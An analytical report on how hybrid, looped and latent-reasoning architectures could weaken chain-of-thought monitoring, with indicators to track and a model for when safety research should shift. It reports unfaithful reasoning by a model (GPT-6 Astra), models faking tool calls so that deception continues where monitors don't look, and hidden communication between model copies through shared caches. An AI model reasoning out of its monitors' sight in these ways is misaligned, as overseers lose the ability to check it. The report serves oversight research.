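A looped transformer that runs its whole stack k times for each token has k times the depth. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, so looping isn't automatically worse than an ordinary design. But adding layers makes every stage of training more expensive, whereas a developer may be able to raise the number of loops after most of training. The experimental model Huginn was trained with up to 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards, according to the blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* An AI-written literature summary in the post reports that later models use fewer loops and that the largest, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two.

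One variant of looping removes the limit on depth. Its loops share a KV cache to save memory, so an early loop for the current token can read what a late loop stored for the previous one. Information can then pass from later layers back to earlier ones without going through an output token. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth in this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens, however few loops there are.

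Latent chains of thought, such as COCONUT's, replace written tokens with the top layer's vectors. A full-bandwidth transformer writes an ordinary token and combines it with the vector, so the visible text continues alongside a second, unreadable channel.

The table applies the rules of Sheffield and colleagues to the 60-layer transformer with a depth of 5,340.

| Design | Hidden passes in a row | Depth |
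|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1 | 5,340 |
| Looped transformer, whole stack run 4 times | 4 | 21,360 |
| Latent chain of thought, 1,000 hidden steps | 1,000 | 5.3 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 10,000 tokens | 10,000 | 53 million |

Wang and colleagues say that their full-bandwidth design adds no depth when it generates text. This seems to contradict the last row, but they count the whole path, including the parts that pass through tokens. A standard transformer that writes 10,000 tokens also runs 10,000 passes in a row, but a reader can inspect what goes from each pass to the next. The new channel gives the model an equally long path that nobody can read.

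The design is also practical. Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens. The models matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often reasoned in fewer words. The feedback adds less than 1% to the computation per token, and developers can add it to an ordinary model in the last quarter of training.

After three passes over a text, further passes hardly changed the model's internal vectors. This is reassuring because a calculation about three passes deep, far less than the 10,000 in the table, could reproduce most of what the feedback did. However, Wang and colleagues trained the feedback to predict text. Reinforcement learning on hard problems might teach a model to use the feedback more.

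### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra, reportedly a looped transformer, is the first leading model to raise these questions in practice. Kahn reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

If Jakub Pachocki measured depth the way Sheffield and colleagues do, his statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's rules out hundreds of loops in normal use. It leaves open whether the loops share a cache and whether OpenAI could easily run more of them. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, compared the number of loops to a dial that might be set low only for now. The ratio to GPT-4 also gives little indication of how Astra's depth compares with that of OpenAI's more recent models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues consider it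 possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as those models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A second model read each model's chain of thought and answered questions about what it had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. This monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes left its chain of thought almost empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models wrote equally long chains of thought. It remained in others, including one where a patient's opinion influenced Astra's medical answers but the written reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion.

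Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. When told to follow a rule such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of cases with chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

It is unclear whether the architecture contributed to this. Pachocki wrote that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architecture. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the increase in control. It doesn't say this about Astra's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, although it found that the two increased together. Citing tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI says the length of the tasks Astra can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

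Greater depth could account for a change of that size. The blog post on Astra cites an estimate from open-weight models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the length by about 6, and tripling it by about 18. This is weak evidence, because the post's author, who worked on the estimate, has limited confidence in it and expects loops to help less than extra layers. Better training could also have produced the improvement. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear and say only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being an important part of it.

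It is also uncertain how much depth would be dangerous. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute consulted experts on circuit complexity and concluded that a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low. The attack on Hugging Face, in which the models faked tool calls, suggests the same. A model that can fake tool calls needs only enough hidden reasoning to set up the deception, and can then do the rest of its thinking where monitors don't look. The blog post's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth is too little to do this robustly, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough.

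### Which kinds of recurrence matter

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, addressed this question in an *Issue Brief* in January 2026. The brief recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It lists transformers and mixtures of experts as meeting this condition and doesn't discuss hybrids.

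The advice isn't binding. Other considerations may override it, according to the brief, and "all else equal" is a weak condition when a new design saves money or improves results. Several Microsoft researchers helped develop the full-bandwidth transformer, so the advice has not kept a member company from exploring designs that would fail the test.

The recurrent layers in today's hybrids can roughly double a model's depth, but a long chain of reasoning still has to go through tokens, because nothing else carries information from the upper layers back to the lower ones. The same is true of a looped transformer with separate caches as long as it uses few loops, so the number of loops is the figure to ask for. Nonlinear recurrence would be a more serious change, because hidden depth could then grow with the length of the text, though only within a layer. The most serious change would be feedback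 from the top of the stack to the bottom, whether through latent reasoning steps, a second channel beside the tokens or a shared cache.

The share of recurrent layers in a model is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning it can hide. A model made only of recurrent layers like KDA would be bad at recalling details but would still have to write out a long argument. A transformer with full attention in every layer would not have to write the argument out if its top layers fed back into its bottom ones.

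## Which indicators could be tracked

A change of architecture could partly replace attention, eliminate it, or introduce long hidden reasoning. No single indicator is enough for early warning of all three, but seven together cover most of what outsiders can observe.

| Indicator | Definition | Main data source | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent share | Recurrent layers as a share of all layers that move information between tokens | Configuration files, model cards | Partial replacement |
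| Capability gap | Score of the best model of any kind minus that of the best known hybrid | Artificial Analysis, UK AI Security Institute | Partial replacement |
| Largest hybrid | Total and active parameters | Model cards | Partial replacement |
| Persistence | Whether a developer's newer models still have recurrent layers | Successive releases | Partial replacement |
| Full-attention layers | Layers in which each token reads all earlier tokens | Configuration files | End of attention |
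| Tool delay | Months from the release of a model to the first interpretability tool of a given kind | Research papers, tool libraries | How far interpretability lags |
| Opaque serial depth | Longest computation without a human-readable step | Configuration files, company statements | Hidden reasoning |

### The share of recurrent layers

A model's recurrent share depends on which layers are counted. According to Raschka, Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers, six attention layers and 23 mixture-of-experts layers. Its recurrent share is 79% (23 of 29) without the mixture-of-experts layers and 44% (23 of 52) with them. The table leaves out feed-forward layers, including mixture-of-experts layers.

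| Model | Released | Recurrent layers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | Mar 2024 | 28 of 32 | 88% |
| MiniMax-01 | Jan 2025 | 70 of 80 | 88% |
| Nemotron-H 56B | Apr 2025 | 54 of 64 | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next | Sep 2025 | 36 of 48 | 75% |
| Kimi Linear | Oct 2025 | 20 of 27 | 74% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | 23 of 29 | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 | Feb 2026 | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mar 2026 | 40 of 48 | 83% |
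| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 69 of 93 | 74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Aug 2026 | 34 of 45 | 76% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nov 2026 | 69 of 93 | 74% |

Within hybrids, the share is not rising. Moonshot has stayed at 74% across three models over 13 months, and Alibaba has stayed at 75% since Qwen3-Next. Models with delta-rule layers (Gated DeltaNet or KDA) are all between 74% and 76%, while those with Mamba or Lightning Attention are between 79% and 88%. The average has fallen since 2024 mainly because delta-rule layers became popular. A share of 85% would therefore be a real change for a new delta-rule model but not for a new Mamba model.

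The share can also stay the same even when a model changes greatly. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same 74% share as K3, although Moonshot replaced every attention layer.

Developers' adoption of hybrids can be tracked in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of diagrams and fact sheets that had 102 models on 5 September 2026. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a slightly earlier count of 101 models, includes 22 with recurrent layers. All but one of these, xLSTM 7B, also use attention. The 101 models can be sorted by the date they entered the gallery, using Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026).

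| Added to the gallery | Models | With recurrent layers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2026 | 72 | 11 | 15% |
| June 2026 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| July 2026 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| August 2026 | 8 | 6 | 75% |

Raschka added ten more models between 1 September and 17 October, and between 10% and 40% of them are hybrids. Ember-1 certainly has recurrent layers, because it inherits Kimi K3's architecture. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL probably has them too, and the changelog describes two others only as hybrid sparse-attention designs. Extending this trend in August would have put the share near 100% by the autumn, but monthly counts of about ten models are too noisy to show a trend.

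The gallery is also a biased sample. According to *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026), Raschka adds models when their technical reports and configurations become available, so closed models are missing. Jamba, MiniMax-01 and Nemotron-H are missing too. In the gallery, the first hybrid from a large developer is therefore Qwen3-Next, which came out 18 months after Jamba, and the rise of hybrids looks later and steeper than it was.

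Counting models instead of independent decisions introduces another bias. Alibaba, NVIDIA, Ant Group and Moonshot made 16 of the 22 recurrent models. BTL-3, also counted as recurrent, is an adapter for an existing Qwen model, so its makers did not choose an architecture.

A list of leading models avoids some of these problems. In the Alibaba survey of eleven leading open-weight models from September 2026, five had recurrent layers. If recurrent layers make up about three quarters of the layers in each of those five, their average share across all eleven models is 34%. In January 2026, the flagships of both Alibaba and Moonshot still had no recurrent layers. So the share has settled at about three quarters in most new hybrids, but the average across leading open-weight models is still rising as more of them become hybrids.

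### Capability and size

In July 2026 the capability gap was three points on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3, the best hybrid, ranked first among open-weight models. These results predate the models released in November.

An average over many tests can hide large differences between individual results. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 was far behind the leading closed models in an independent British test of hacking skills, and that it also lagged in mathematics. The article suggests that a possible reason is distillation, meaning Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on the outputs of stronger models. If so, a small gap on popular benchmarks is weaker evidence of what the architecture can do, because some of K3's ability came from models that may not be hybrids.

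The largest hybrid, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Jamba had 52 billion 28 months earlier, so the record has doubled about every five months. Active parameters have grown much more slowly. Jamba 1.5 Large used 94 billion parameters for each token in August 2024, and K3 uses 104 billion, an increase of only 11% in almost two years. Nearly all the growth since then has been in experts that are inactive for a given token.

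The record also depends heavily on one company. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. For most of that time, the largest Kimi model was a transformer. When Moonshot switched designs, the size record for hybrids rose from one trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The increase shows that Moonshot trusted the hybrid design with its most expensive model, but it reflects a single decision.

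### Whether developers keep the design

A second generation of hybrid models is stronger evidence of a shift than a first launch, because the developer has already seen how the first generation performed in use. Of the eight developers that had large hybrids before July 2026, four have stayed with the design.

| Developer | First large hybrid | A newer model | Recurrent layers in the newer model |
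|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 | Jamba | – | Development stopped in 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 | MiniMax M3 | No |
| Tencent | Hunyuan TurboS | Hy4-preview | No |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-H | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Yes |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 H-Small | Granite 4.1 30B | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi Linear | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes |
| Ant Group | Ling 2.5 | Ling 3.0 Flash | Yes |

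The entries for Tencent and IBM come from the categories in Raschka's count. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B appears there only under ordinary attention, and Tencent's Hy4-preview only under compressed and sparse attention. Tencent and IBM thus also went back, but of the three developers, only MiniMax explained its decision at length. IBM may still use recurrent layers in models the gallery doesn't list.

A first large hybrid led to a lasting commitment in four of eight cases, which gives a rough base rate. AI21 is a doubtful case because it kept the design for two years and stopped for commercial reasons. Without it, the rate is four of seven. Alibaba and Moonshot, the two developers that started with delta-rule layers, have both kept them, but they started later than most of the others and have had less time to drop them.

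One indicator is whether a developer keeps a hybrid design in later models, but the result depends on how many generations are checked. MiniMax kept its hybrid design from MiniMax-01 to M1 and dropped it in the model after that, so a tracker who checked only the first successor would have recorded the design as retained.

### Attention layers, tools and hidden depth

The number of full-attention layers fell from 24 in Kimi K3 to zero in K3.1 Pro within 100 days. The 24 sparse layers that replaced them can still look up any earlier token, so the drop alone does not show that leading open-weight models are abandoning attention.

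These layers are also easy to miscount. The 11 attention layers of GLM-5.3-Flash combine multi-head latent attention with sparse attention, so Raschka's count lists the model under both. Someone searching for "multi-head latent attention" would record 11 full-attention layers, but someone searching for "sparse attention" would record none.

A second count, the number of layers whose stored record grows with the text, solves both problems. K3.1 Pro still has 24 such layers, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 12 and GLM-5.3-Flash has 11. Among the 101 models in the gallery, only xLSTM 7B has none, and it is about 400 times smaller than K3. By this measure, there is no sign yet that leading developers are giving up attention.

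Tool delay needs to be measured separately for each kind of tool. Sparse autoencoders for Qwen3.5's residual stream appeared three months after the model's release, and a detailed account of how its recurrent layers steer a lookup appeared after nine. K3's weights came out on 27 July 2026, but the largest hybrid whose recurrent states researchers have studied in published work is still Nemotron-H 47B, so the delay for K3 is more than four months so far.

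An average over finished cases would make the delay look too short, because it would leave out K3 and every other model that nobody has studied yet. A tracker should count the delay as over only when a tool passes a test on a model of the relevant size, not as soon as the tool exists, since the autoencoder for recurrent states failed on a slightly larger Qwen model.

Opaque serial depth is the only one of the seven indicators that bears directly on hidden reasoning. K3's depth is at most about twice that of a transformer with the same dimensions. Raw depth figures are hard to compare because they depend on how depth is calculated. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests reporting depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated in the same way. If a company rearranges its calculation to get a lower figure, it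 should apply the same rearrangement to the open-weight model.

Even a correct depth figure can miss a problem. Several copies of a model could communicate in a form that people can't read by exchanging parts of their KV caches. Redwood Research warns that this might raise the measured depth only slightly.

### How much warning smaller models gave

The lead time depends on which early model starts the clock and which later one stops it.

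| Early sign | Later event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba, Mar 2024 | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 28 months |
| Kimi Linear, Oct 2025 | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 9 months |
| Qwen3-Next, Sep 2025 | Qwen3.5, Feb 2026 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Aug 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Nov 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

The 28-month lead time is of limited practical use, because in March 2024 nobody could know which of many new designs would reach a leading model, and three of the developers that followed AI21 later went back to attention. The lead times of five and nine months are more realistic, because in each case the same developer tried the design in a small model and then put it in its flagship. The last row covers the switch from full to sparse attention inside a hybrid. Its lead time would be nine months if measured from MiniCPM-SALA, a less prominent February 2026 model.

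Whether five to nine months is enough depends on the work. If autoencoders for the residual stream take three months, researchers who start as soon as the small model appears will finish two to six months before the flagship. If a careful study of the recurrent layers takes nine months, they will finish when Moonshot's flagship appears and four months after Alibaba's. This assumes that results from the small model carry over to the large one.

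All these lead times come from designs that succeeded, so the early signs look more reliable than they were. MiniMax-01 would also have counted as an early sign, although its design did not succeed.

Future lead times may also be shorter. New architectures take time to deploy, and one reason is that developers have to write fast GPU code for them. Moonshot AI reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising such code. If AI takes over more of this engineering, a developer could move a design from a small model to its flagship in less than five months.

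### The blind spot of closed models

A closed developer can skip the public preview, which reduces the lead time to zero. Outsiders also can't measure most of the indicators for closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because they don't know the recurrent share, the size or the number of attention layers. The capability gap is uncertain too, since the true gap in July 2026 was zero if Claude Fable 5 was a hybrid.

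The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and number of parameters, but not to publish them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. The form's field for a general description of the architecture gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, and a developer of a hybrid or a looped transformer could arguably write much the same. The form has no field for layer counts, loops or opaque serial depth, and regulators receive the completed form only when they request it. It could help a regulator who asks follow-up questions, but researchers can't use it to measure any of the seven indicators.

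Developers could instead report how well monitoring works without revealing the design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four measures: whether the chain of thought reads naturally, whether it is faithful to the model's actual reasoning, whether a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much access to the chain of thought improves the monitor's results. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no company reported all four measures, but each had been reported by at least one, so it is hard to argue that any of them is impossible to disclose. These measures are less useful for early warning because they show a loss of monitorability only after someone has trained a model that is harder to monitor.

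Redwood Research's proposal of September 2026 aims at an earlier point. It asks AI companies to do three things:

1. Report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, with an outside evaluator to check the figures. "Near-frontier" covers every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes.
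2. Share their evidence on monitorability about every six months and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own tests. In one such test, a model has to carry out a hidden task while a monitor reads its chain of thought. Testers first only prompt the model to avoid detection and later fine-tune it to do so.
3. Publish a policy on which architectures could weaken monitoring, what evidence would clear them, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

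Including prototypes matters most for lead time, because a company can still drop a design at that stage without losing much money, and outsiders would hear of the design before customers depend on it. None of the seven indicators gives a signal that early. Redwood Research also wants companies to indicate how much they invest in concerning designs, for example as a share of research computing power or a number of researchers.

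Companies will object that reporting a depth figure reveals trade secrets. The proposal tries to limit this problem by letting evaluators verify the figure through interviews with employees, without having to see the architecture. Employees could also report false statements to the evaluator. Another measure a company could report compares a model's ability without a chain of thought with its overall ability. If a new design raises ability without a chain of thought much more than past progress would predict, the model is probably doing more of its reasoning without writing it out.

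OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra's depth with GPT-4's is hard for outsiders to interpret, because GPT-4's architecture is secret and no outsider has confirmed the ratio. A multiple of an open-weight model's depth, checked by an evaluator, would be just as brief and more meaningful to them. However, Redwood Research's scheme would not reveal an ordinary hybrid. A closed model with K3's mix of layers would show only a modest increase in depth, which extra attention layers could equally have caused. Interpretability researchers need to know which layers a model has, and the scheme would not give them that information.

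### A wager on the transformer

A well-known bet shows how hard it is to define a shift away from the transformer. Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on most language benchmarks. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face bet against it. The proposition, as reproduced on the Manifold prediction market page *Is attention all you need?*, does not define "Transformer-like".

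In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2022) asked Rush about the bet. Rush had made it out of interest in S4, an early state-space model from the same line of research as Mamba, but already expected to lose. Training very large models requires years of planning, so developers avoid big changes. Chip makers then build hardware for the transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to try. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. When Potts asked whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks would count, Rush didn't know and said the two sides would have to work it out.

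Neither side of the bet between Rush and Frankle seems to have planned for a model that is mostly recurrent but keeps some attention. A trader on Manifold reported Rush's view that a mixture of experts still counts as a transformer if its experts are transformers. Another asked about Jamba, but the reply came from a trader, not Rush or Frankle, and didn't settle the matter. Descendants of S4 now make up most of the token-mixing layers in NVIDIA's models, so Rush could be right about the science and still lose the bet.

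Other questions on the same site do define their terms, and they disagree.

| Question on Manifold | Rule for hybrids | Kimi K3 | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* | Whatever does most of the mixing between tokens decides; linear attention counts as attention, state-space layers don't | Transformer | Probably not a transformer |
| *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* | A hybrid's success doesn't count against transformers | Transformer side | Transformer side |
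| *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* | A significant fusion of a transformer with other parts counts as different | New architecture | New architecture |

The first rule measures the mixing by parameter count, but it is less precise than that suggests. It puts K3 and Nemotron 3 Super in different categories because their recurrent layers have different family names, even though neither KDA nor Mamba-2 keeps a record that grows with the text.

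Loose wording may also affect the forecasts. Manifold gave Frankle a 64% chance of winning, while Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) showed 98% for nearly the same proposition. The ambiguity of "Transformer-like" is only one possible reason for the difference, since both markets are small and the figures may be from different days. With less than four weeks left, 98% seems closer to the truth, because no known hybrid leads on most benchmarks and press reports describe Astra, one of the strongest models, as a looped transformer. Rush could win only if a leading closed model turned out to be a hybrid and both sides agreed that this meant it was not a transformer.

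A better criterion would be a property that anyone can check in a configuration file. The criterion for partial replacement could be that more than half of the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on a named index have recurrent layers. In September 2026, five of eleven had them, just short of half. The criterion for the end of attention could be that at least one of the ten has no layer whose stored record grows with the text. None of the eleven met that condition. A criterion for hidden reasoning could use a multiple of the depth of a named open-weight transformer.

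The wording must also specify how to treat a leading model whose architecture is secret. Manifold's question about the first AGI falls back on the developer's description of the model, which would let the developer's marketing determine the outcome. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts results that are too close to call as a win for transformers. That rule is reasonable for a bet, which needs a winner, but an early warning that used it would treat missing information as evidence that transformers still lead. A tracker should therefore record such a model as unknown and publish the number of unknowns next to the reading.

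## When to redirect research effort

A research group needs a rule for when to act on these indicators of architectural change. Suppose a team studies attention heads in transformers. If it switches to recurrent layers and transformers remain dominant, it has wasted much of the effort. If it stays and transformers lose their place, it has no working tools for the models that matter. A simple decision model, with illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows what the choice depends on.

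### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability of a relevant shift, c the cost of redirecting when no such shift comes, and L the loss from being unprepared when one does. The expected cost of redirecting is (1 − p)·c, and the expected cost of staying is p·L. Redirecting is better when

p > c/(c + L)

With c = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 20%. It is well below 50% because being unprepared is four times as bad as redirecting for nothing. L is net of the effort spent on preparation, so if preparation takes 1 unit of effort and prevents a loss of 5 units, L is 4.

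Doctors face the same kind of choice when a diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* describes how Pauker and Kassirer looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient have equal expected utility.

Suppose the team starts with a 10% probability of a shift, or odds of 1 to 9. A new signal multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the signal is if a shift is coming than if none is. A signal with a ratio of 3 raises the probability to 25% (odds of 3 to 9), and the team should redirect. A signal with a ratio of 1.5 raises it to only 14% (odds of 1.5 to 9), and the team should wait.

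Two independent signals with a ratio of 1.5 each would just reach the break-even ratio of 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). But signals about architectures are rarely independent. For example, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash both use KDA. The second release partly reflects Z.ai's decision to adopt Moonshot's layer, so it adds less evidence than a separate discovery would.

### How false alarms and lead time change the answer

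False alarms lower the likelihood ratio. A signal that appears before 90% of shifts has a ratio of 3 if it also appears in 30% of cases where no shift follows, but only 1.5 if it appears in 60% of those cases.

Lead time matters because late preparation prevents less of the loss. Suppose the team needs nine months to prepare but the signal comes only five months before the shift. If each month of work prevents an equal share of the loss, the team can prevent five ninths of it, and the threshold rises to

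1/(1 + 4 × 5/9) ≈ 31%

A probability of 25% is then no longer enough. The assumption of equal shares is crude. A half-finished tool may be useless, but a tool that arrives four months late can still help with models people still use.

The next table shows the total losses over 100 cases. Ten of these end in a shift, and the signal appears before nine of the ten.

| Policy | False alarms | Warning | Total loss |
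|---|---|---|---|
| Never redirect | 0 | – | 40 |
| Always redirect | 90 | – | 90 |
| Redirect on the signal | 27 | 9 months | 31 |
| Redirect on the signal | 54 | 9 months | 58 |
| Redirect on the signal | 27 | 5 months | 47 |
| Redirect on the signal | 3 | 5 months | 23 |

With 27 false alarms and nine months of warning, the team does better to follow the signal than never to redirect. If the false alarms double or the warning shrinks to five months, the team would do better to ignore the signal.

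A team often has to trade confidence against lead time. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), who surveyed and interviewed experts on disaster relief that starts before the disaster, identify this as one of three main trade-offs in designing such systems. They also distinguish between the risk from a forecast's known uncertainty and the risk that the forecasting system itself is wrong. For architectures, the second risk is probably larger. The best available base rate is that four of eight developers kept their hybrid designs, and eight cases are too few to support a precise likelihood ratio.

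Some changes are too unpredictable to assign even a rough probability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes evolutions of the current approach, which already have large research communities, from paradigm shifts such as completely novel architectures. It considers paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. Hybrids fit its description of an evolution. The threshold model is therefore somewhat useful for hybrids and for looped or latent designs, which researchers are already building, but of little use for an architecture nobody has thought of yet.

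### How much safety research would carry over

The size of L depends on how much existing work would still be useful after a shift, and safety researchers disagree about this.

The optimists argue that much of the work would carry over even to AIs that differ from today's models far more than hybrids do. Their best example is black-box testing. Researchers need only a model's inputs and outputs to find out whether it can carry out a cyberattack, or whether it behaves differently when it believes it is in training, so they can run the same tests on any architecture.

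Many training experiments should also be easy to repeat. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and then check whether auditors can find it. This experiment requires a way to train the new AI but no particular kind of layer, and coding agents could do most of the rerunning.

The argument that interpretability methods will transfer is more theoretical. Sparse autoencoders rely on a model using only a few of its concepts at a time. Optimists expect this to hold for other architectures because no single task needs everything a general system knows. If different AIs also learn similar representations of the world, researchers could translate a new model's internal vectors into concepts they have already identified in language models.

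Today's models will probably also help build, test and monitor whatever replaces them, so making today's models more trustworthy would be useful even if none of the methods worked directly on their successors.

The optimists make several exceptions. Research on chains of thought would transfer badly to an AI that doesn't write out its reasoning. Repeating an experiment on a different kind of AI might also be less informative than the original, because that AI could generalise differently. For instance, a personality test that reliably identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about the new system. Better-aligned models could also speed up research on capabilities as well as on safety.

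They also see no reason in principle why steering should transfer, although it has worked to some extent on recurrent models. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have adapted knowledge editing to these models too.

The sceptics reply that a safety method depends on its substrate, meaning the algorithm and hardware a system runs on. Interpretability researchers assume that a model's structure will stay stable enough for their tools to keep working, and that they can predict behaviour from that structure. The first assumption has already failed once, when the transformer let information bypass the step-by-step processing that tools for recurrent networks relied on, and much of the earlier work lost value.

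Mamba is a milder example. Its layers compute an implicit form of attention, but researchers still had to alter the transformer tools for it. The sceptics conclude that adapting tools from one system to another takes skilled work each time, even when the two systems are equivalent on paper.

Some of their examples don't involve a new architecture. For instance, a probe that detects planning inside a model may miss a plan the model keeps in an external file. They also worry that AI systems will design new architectures without regard to whether people can understand them. But they concede that the changes so far have been minor and that researchers have managed to rework their tools.

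Both sides accept that some methods depend on a model's internals, and they differ mainly on how much must be redone and how much effort that would take. Hybrids give some evidence for each side. Tools that read the residual stream were adapted to hybrids within months, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* found that a lookup mechanism transfers between two types of recurrent layer. The sceptics can point to the autoencoder for recurrent states, which failed on a slightly larger model.

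L therefore differs between research programmes. With c = 1, a team that runs black-box tests might have an L of 0.1 and a threshold of 91%, so it should almost never redirect. A team that relies on written reasoning might have an L of 10 and a threshold of 9%. The relevant p also differs. Changing a model's layers poses little risk to black-box tests, but the risk to monitoring of written reasoning depends on whether models can reason at length without writing.

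### Staged responses

So far the team has had only two options, to redirect everything or nothing. It can do better by splitting the response into steps with different costs:

| Step | Added cost if no shift comes | Added loss prevented if one does | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat key results on a hybrid | 0.05 | 1 | 5% |
| Port tools | 0.2 | 1.5 | 12% |
| Move the whole programme | 0.75 | 1.5 | 33% |

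The costs still add up to 1 and the prevented losses to 4, but the 10% starting probability now justifies repeating key results before any signal arrives. The weak signal, which raises the probability to 14%, also justifies porting tools. The stronger signal raises it to 25%, but that no longer justifies moving the whole programme. The two cheaper steps have already prevented much of the loss, so the move would prevent less.

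Medicine and disaster relief use similar steps. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that doctors do nothing below a test threshold, treat without further tests above a higher treatment threshold, and investigate in between. The Financial Protection Forum's *Windows of Action* (2025) recommends dealing with false alarms in disaster funding by providing limited money for readiness early on and larger sums closer to the event.

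The team can learn how much the later steps are worth by repeating key results on a hybrid. If a lie detector trained on the residual stream works as well on a hybrid as on a transformer, there is little to port. Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 are a convenient pair for this work because they are more closely matched than Kimi K3 and any transformer.

Porting a method is a larger step, because the team has to do something like extend circuit tracing to recurrent layers or build a working decoder for their states. Moving a programme means giving up work that only makes sense for the old design. For example, a group that studies attention heads would stop studying them, and a group that monitors chains of thought would switch to methods that don't need them.

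### Which triggers have been met

Each step needs a trigger that outsiders can check. The triggers below are based on the indicators, and programmes that depend on different parts of a model have separate ones.

| Step | Indicator | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat key results | Capability gap | An open-weight hybrid performs about as well as a transformer with similar active size | Met in March 2024 by Jamba |
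| Port tools | Recurrent share, tool delay | A leading developer's open-weight model is mostly recurrent and uses a layer that existing tools don't cover | Met in January 2025 by MiniMax-01, and again that autumn by Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear |
| Move attention research | Layers whose stored record grows with the text | One of the ten best open-weight models has none | Not met |
| Move chain-of-thought research | Opaque serial depth | A leading model has five times the depth of a standard transformer with the same dimensions, or feeds results from its top layers back to the bottom without writing them out | Not met by any known open-weight leader, uncertain for closed models |

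The trigger for porting is deliberately early, because a team that waited for a hybrid to lead the open-weight rankings would have started in July 2026, when K3 was already in use. The early trigger is less reliable, since half of the developers later dropped their hybrids. But porting is worthwhile at a 12% chance that the alarm is correct, so a 50% rate of false alarms is acceptable. Work prompted by a false alarm may also be useful later. MiniMax abandoned the Lightning Attention it had used in MiniMax-01, but Ant Group used it in Ling 2.5 a year later, and tools made for MiniMax-01 could have helped with Ling 2.5.

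Researchers have done only part of the work that these triggers call for. In August 2026, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* still described the internal activation dynamics of hybrids as poorly understood. The largest gap is still in research on the recurrent state. For open-weight models, these two steps no longer depend on a forecast, because hybrids already exist.

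The fivefold limit on depth is a judgement call. It is above K3's depth, which is at most about double the standard, and below the ten- or twentyfold increase over GPT-4 that, by one guess, might allow robust hidden deception. A lower limit would give more warning, but harmless calculations, like the long normalisation steps in DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also trigger it.

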